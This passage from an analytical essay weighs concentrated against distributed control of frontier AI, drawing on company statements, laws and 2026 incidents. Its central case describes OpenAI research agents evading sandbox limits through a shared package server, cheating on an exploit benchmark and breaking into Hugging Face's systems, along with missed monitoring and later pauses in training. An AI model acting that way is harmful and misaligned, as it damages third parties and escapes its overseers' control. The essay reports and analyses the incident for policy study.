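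Altman accepts that the risks are real but argues that somebody can use a real danger as a pretext, as governments have often done with emergencies. The warning also suits OpenAI, which sells AI to as many people as possible and whose main competitor had just restricted its best model on safety grounds. Altman repeated the warning on a podcast in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reports that people took his remarks as a reference to Dario Amodei.

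Wide access to a product is also different from wide control over it. Hundreds of millions of people can use ChatGPT, but OpenAI decides what it will do and when to change it. In the same statement of principles, Altman defends buying enormous amounts of computing power and bringing more of the supply chain inside the company. He says this will make AI cheap enough for everyone, but it would also make OpenAI harder to compete with. OpenAI's record on regulation is also disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that Calvin, a critic whose group Encode campaigns on AI policy, accused the company of using intimidation to undermine SB 53 while California was still debating it.

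In February 2026, Amodei said on a podcast hosted by the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in his industry, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". According to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026), he thought it was partly chance that a few people had ended up running companies that grew so fast. He and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but this would reduce their votes at Anthropic only if they gave away voting shares.

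Amodei also said that warning about risks "is not in our commercial interest". This is only partly convincing. Such warnings could put customers off, and the rules he proposes would slow Anthropic down. But a reputation for caution helps a company sell to banks and governments, and it attracts researchers who worry about safety. Quartz wrote that he had delivered his January 2026 warning about AI "from a podium built out of venture capital". Anthropic also earns its money from closed models, so free open-weight models threaten its sales as well as, in his view, public safety.

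In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter from July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and would let large, responsible institutions check smaller bad actors. He was also unusually frank about Meta's own interest, saying that selling access to AI models wasn't its business model, so giving them away cost it less than it would cost its competitors. Free models also put pressure on those competitors' prices and keep Meta from depending on any of them.

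A year later, in his letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open. He may have become more worried about safety, but Meta was also starting to spend far more on AI, and a company has less reason to give away a model that costs more to build. His case for open models is just as strong even though Meta has a reason to apply it selectively, but other people should not count on Meta to keep releasing such models.

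### When each side is right

The number of developers matters less than the risk each one poses. Suppose twenty developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is about 18%. A single project would be safer only if its own chance of disaster, including the chance that somebody abused its monopoly, was below 18%. If each of the twenty had only a 0.1% chance, the single project would have to stay below 2%. People who accept this arithmetic can still reasonably disagree about whether one project is safer, depending on how much they trust governments to run it and how much they trust the average developer.

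Control by a few is safer if a single failure can do irreversible harm that defenders can't prepare for, as with an AI model that makes it much easier to create a pandemic. The few must also be able to keep others out and agree not to race each other. If they can't, cutting the number of companies from five to two may not reduce the risk much. In the race model with full enmity and known capabilities, it lowers the chance of disaster only from 83% to 67%.

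Control by many is safer if the main danger is abuse of power or a mistake that a small group wouldn't notice, if defenders can use the same systems as attackers, and if those in control are independent of one another. Ten companies that hire from the same community and rent the same data centres provide less protection than ten independent ones. An outside inspector with the power to block a release might add more protection than an eleventh company.

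The answer can also differ by capability. A government could allow open release of models that write software or translate languages, and restrict only those that give substantial help with biological weapons. For models that can hack, delaying release by a few months might let defenders repair the most important systems first. A temporary restriction concentrates less power than a permanent one, as long as someone other than the company decides when it ends.

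## What has restrained AI leaders in practice

OpenAI twice paused the training of its most capable models in 2026, after its AI agents had broken into computers they were supposed to leave alone. No regulator ordered either pause. OpenAI's management decided when to stop, what to fix and when to start again, so the pauses are a useful case for examining whether anyone else could have made those decisions.

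### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it didn't intend to release. In many of the training environments, the agents had no permitted access to the internet or to one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions by leaving one another messages on an internal server for software packages and making the same server send requests to the internet for them.

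In July OpenAI tested its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Agents stuck on these shared what they found and began looking for answers on other companies' systems. From 11 July they used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Most of them had already found the right answer by cheating, but they expected the grader to check their method too. The grader did not check it, so the attack did not help them.

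Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. By then OpenAI would have had difficulty keeping the matter quiet, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion.

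*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team rebuilt it and let the tests resume because the people handling the problem didn't understand what the messages meant. OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

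### Who decided on the pauses

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then let the work resume case by case. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause partly to early evidence that Astra, the next model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. On 26 August, when OpenAI published its report on the incident, it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

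The second pause came in late September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to agents that had probed government websites. The Press Trust of India reported a different trigger, an agent that got past an internet filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised scope in internal tests.

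OpenAI reported that these decisions brought significant costs and delays to its research, and it estimated that its new monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. So management will sometimes give up speed without being ordered to. It also had selfish reasons, since a company whose agents repeatedly break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits.

Outsiders could check only part of this. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examine internal records of the break-in, and the two groups published their own report. But they were investigating past events, and they needed OpenAI's permission to do it. As far as is publicly known, everyone else had to rely on OpenAI's statements about which training runs had stopped.

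Hardly anyone could have ordered the pauses. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release, but the agents that led the attack came from a model OpenAI never planned to release. No federal AI law let a regulator stop a training run. A court might have granted an injunction if Hugging Face had sued, but the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

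### What staff could do

OpenAI's employees were able to bring Sam Altman back in November 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once. In 2026 many employees of the frontier companies wanted to slow their employers down, but used gentler methods. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the American government to pace AI development. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes her guess that the signers made up about 8 to 10% of all frontier company employees.

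The petition's signatories appealed to Washington, but in September President Trump rejected a slowdown. The petition may have had more effect on the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei used its name for his own plan and linked to its website, and Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks. But the break-in that summer would probably have started the same discussion without the petition.

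Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reports that he left before his equity vested, which makes his resignation better evidence of sincerity than most. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision, and that lawmakers and others outside the field took notice. Alberto's commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* credits Coxon with bringing worries about AI safety into the mainstream.

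Anthropic can easily replace one researcher, so Coxon's influence depended on publicity. Amodei published his call for a slower pace within days of Coxon's resignation, but gave other reasons. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he was alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the break-in. In posts collected in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI had implied that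 he leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found that the three fired safety researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information and breached trust in ways that went beyond what they had described. The leaders said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

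The firings could discourage other employees in either case. An engineer who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong will probably avoid METR altogether. Jasmine Wang described the message to those who remained as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI, bars developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on the problem. METR is none of these, so an employee who tells METR too much may have no claim under the law.

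### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's plan was meant to let outsiders see what a company was doing without relying on leaks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
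3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that each side is complying.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. An evaluator with this access could have confirmed in August whether OpenAI had stopped the training runs it said it had stopped.

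The companies then had to decide what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publications, sources told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One idea was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once, which would also make it harder for them to compare the two. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and by 8 October its talks with some evaluators had reportedly become more open.

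On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms with METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biological risk non-profit, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

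These terms are a real concession for a company with valuable secrets. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls the original promise excellent but thinks it has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because full access turned out to be costly and annoying even for a well-meaning company. OpenAI was further behind and was still finalising contracts with its assessors on 9 October.

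Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside large banks. But a bank supervisor works for an agency that can fine the bank or restrict its business, while METR can publish a critical report but depends on others to act on it. The companies also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism.

### How rivals affect each other

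Altman's quick promise is the best recent evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that he encourages this by asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

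Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about the practice. He also objects that Anthropic is building superintelligence as fast as it can in order to lead on safety, and that other companies follow it on both speed and safety.

Competition also makes a pause harder to sustain. On the day OpenAI announced that it had slowed down, the trade publication PYMNTS contrasted it with Meta, which was speeding up, in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Amodei's second step is meant to solve this problem, but competitors who agree to limit output can break antitrust law. He concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

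A slowdown would also suit whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf is willing to believe that Amodei's concern is genuine. He agrees that a commercial race is dangerous and concludes from this that Amodei should not set the pace. His argument doesn't depend on Amodei's motives, since an honest leader can also misjudge what pace is safe.

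Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow down, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from some kinds of misuse, but it would also leave the companies' leaders with much better AI than anyone else for longer, which could make a seizure of power easier.

In November, Meta's Alexandr Wang told the industry to leave its "default path". He rejected a "handover of society" to AI and said it was lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that its safety is the only problem left, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. In a second post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said Meta had delayed launching its Muse model for months to make it safer. He added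 that Mark Zuckerberg wanted every company to spend the "vast majority" of its computing power on serving customers rather than on recursive self-improvement.

Meta would find this easier than its competitors because it has billions of users to serve. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that Alexandr Wang doesn't say whether Meta is itself on the default path. "Vast majority" could mean 60% or 95%, and a company that spent 5% of a huge budget on self-improving AI might still develop it first. Without a specific number and someone to check it, the proposal puts little pressure on anybody.

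### Promises and laws

A company can drop a safety promise that becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic has done. Its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge mattered most when rivals were close behind, and the new policy exempts that case, though Anthropic can argue that pausing alone would let less careful companies take over.

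In November Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should expect the company to notice in time.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Since | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Anthropic, which can rewrite it | February 2026 | None in the policy |
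| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Nobody legally; six companies signed it | September 2026 | None |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| The EU's AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

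Trump signed a "super intelligence" safety accord on 29 September with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it "morally binding" but that it creates no new legal requirements. Each company promises to monitor its models, set up an internal team to test the controls, hire an outside auditor and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. Each also promises to ensure that its models don't hack other systems in unintended ways.

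The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and an easy test. The board committee will have limited independence at Meta, where Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any director. On the same day, Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition of the new term within 60 days.

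In July 2026 Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of over $65 billion a year. At that rate, a $1 million fine in California would equal about eight minutes of revenue, while a 3 percent fine in Europe would be about $2 billion. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which no American regulator can do under a comparable law.

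Neither law fits the Hugging Face incident well. The European rules mostly don't cover research on a model before it goes on the market, and the model behind the attack was for internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, under narrower conditions. SB 53 may therefore not have required OpenAI to report agents that took over another company's servers.

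California's SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer has to publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the company breaks its own rules. Companies can respond by promising less. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law, in effect keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as the one "for real".

Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law, then still only a proposal, with required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules on the pace of frontier AI development. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he adds that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not shield companies from lawsuits. He writes, "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete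 solution," which is a surprisingly strong statement from someone who runs one.

Victims can already sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care, without having to prove malice, and OpenAI's report would help them make that case. But courts mainly award compensation for actual damage, and Amodei describes the economic damage from the July attack as minimal. A company may therefore pay very little in court for a near catastrophe.

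### Public opinion

Most Americans distrusted the companies and wanted rules well before the summer of 2026. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, only 31% said they trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, though that was up from 21% two years earlier. In another Gallup survey that year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

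Public opinion can restrain AI leaders only indirectly, through people such as elected representatives or a company's customers. Customers don't seem to have punished OpenAI, whose revenue was reportedly still rising fast in September. Politicians responded more, but cautiously. In mid-September Trump dismissed a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and two weeks later he signed the accord. Public anxiety may have helped change his approach, though it didn't lead to a law.

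China's response made a slowdown harder for any American politician to defend. Alberto reports that the state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

### Safeguards against the leaders themselves

Most of these checks aim to keep AI systems under their developers' control. A leader could still use a perfectly obedient system to gain power. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. His reasons, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), include the companies' large data centres, their expertise with the models and their possible influence over many millions of users. He also argues in the essay that reducing AI's risks will take both voluntary action by companies and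 government action that binds everyone.

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups recommends auditing AI models for secret loyalties, giving several independent groups access to powerful capabilities, and setting rules for how companies use AI internally. METR's staff at Anthropic come closest to being such auditors, with about the same access as the company's risk teams. But an executive who planted a secret loyalty in a model would presumably hide the records from those teams, so METR would need access to records the teams can't see.

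Anthropic shared Claude Mythos with selected organisations, but no outsider could have forced the company to include a hospital or a foreign government. A state that licensed AI companies could require wider access, though it might favour its own agencies.

Rules on internal use are the most neglected of the three. California requires large developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law limits this to risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so it would not cover a chief executive who quietly used AI to gain political influence. The Hugging Face incident also showed how different internal models can be from public ones. OpenAI's researchers had been running its models without the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. The company found that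 adding these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also written rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution, which it uses to shape Claude's behaviour, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizing power has historically required. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by considering whether the process is fair, the power remains accountable and the actors are open about what they are doing.

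In its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance, for persecution or to erode participation in civic life. This is less direct than the clause in which Anthropic instructs its model to disobey the company, because it is mainly a promise about what OpenAI will permit.

The July attack offers some evidence of whether AI systems would make reliable "many hands". A few agents refused to join in once they saw what the others were doing. One reasoned that the break-in was "clearly unethical" and concluded, "We won't." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The refusals didn't stop the attack because other agents were willing to continue. Many soldiers in a human army might hesitate for similar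 reasons, but someone using AI could run more copies and discard those that refused.

A company that writes such a clause can also delete it. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access Claude models, but the company also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it. An executive could ask for a version without the clause and describe it as a research tool. If the company kept advertising the clause, it could face legal claims for misleading customers or, in Anthropic's case, shareholders. But someone would first have to discover the change, most likely an engineer who worked on the training or an evaluator with access to the training records.
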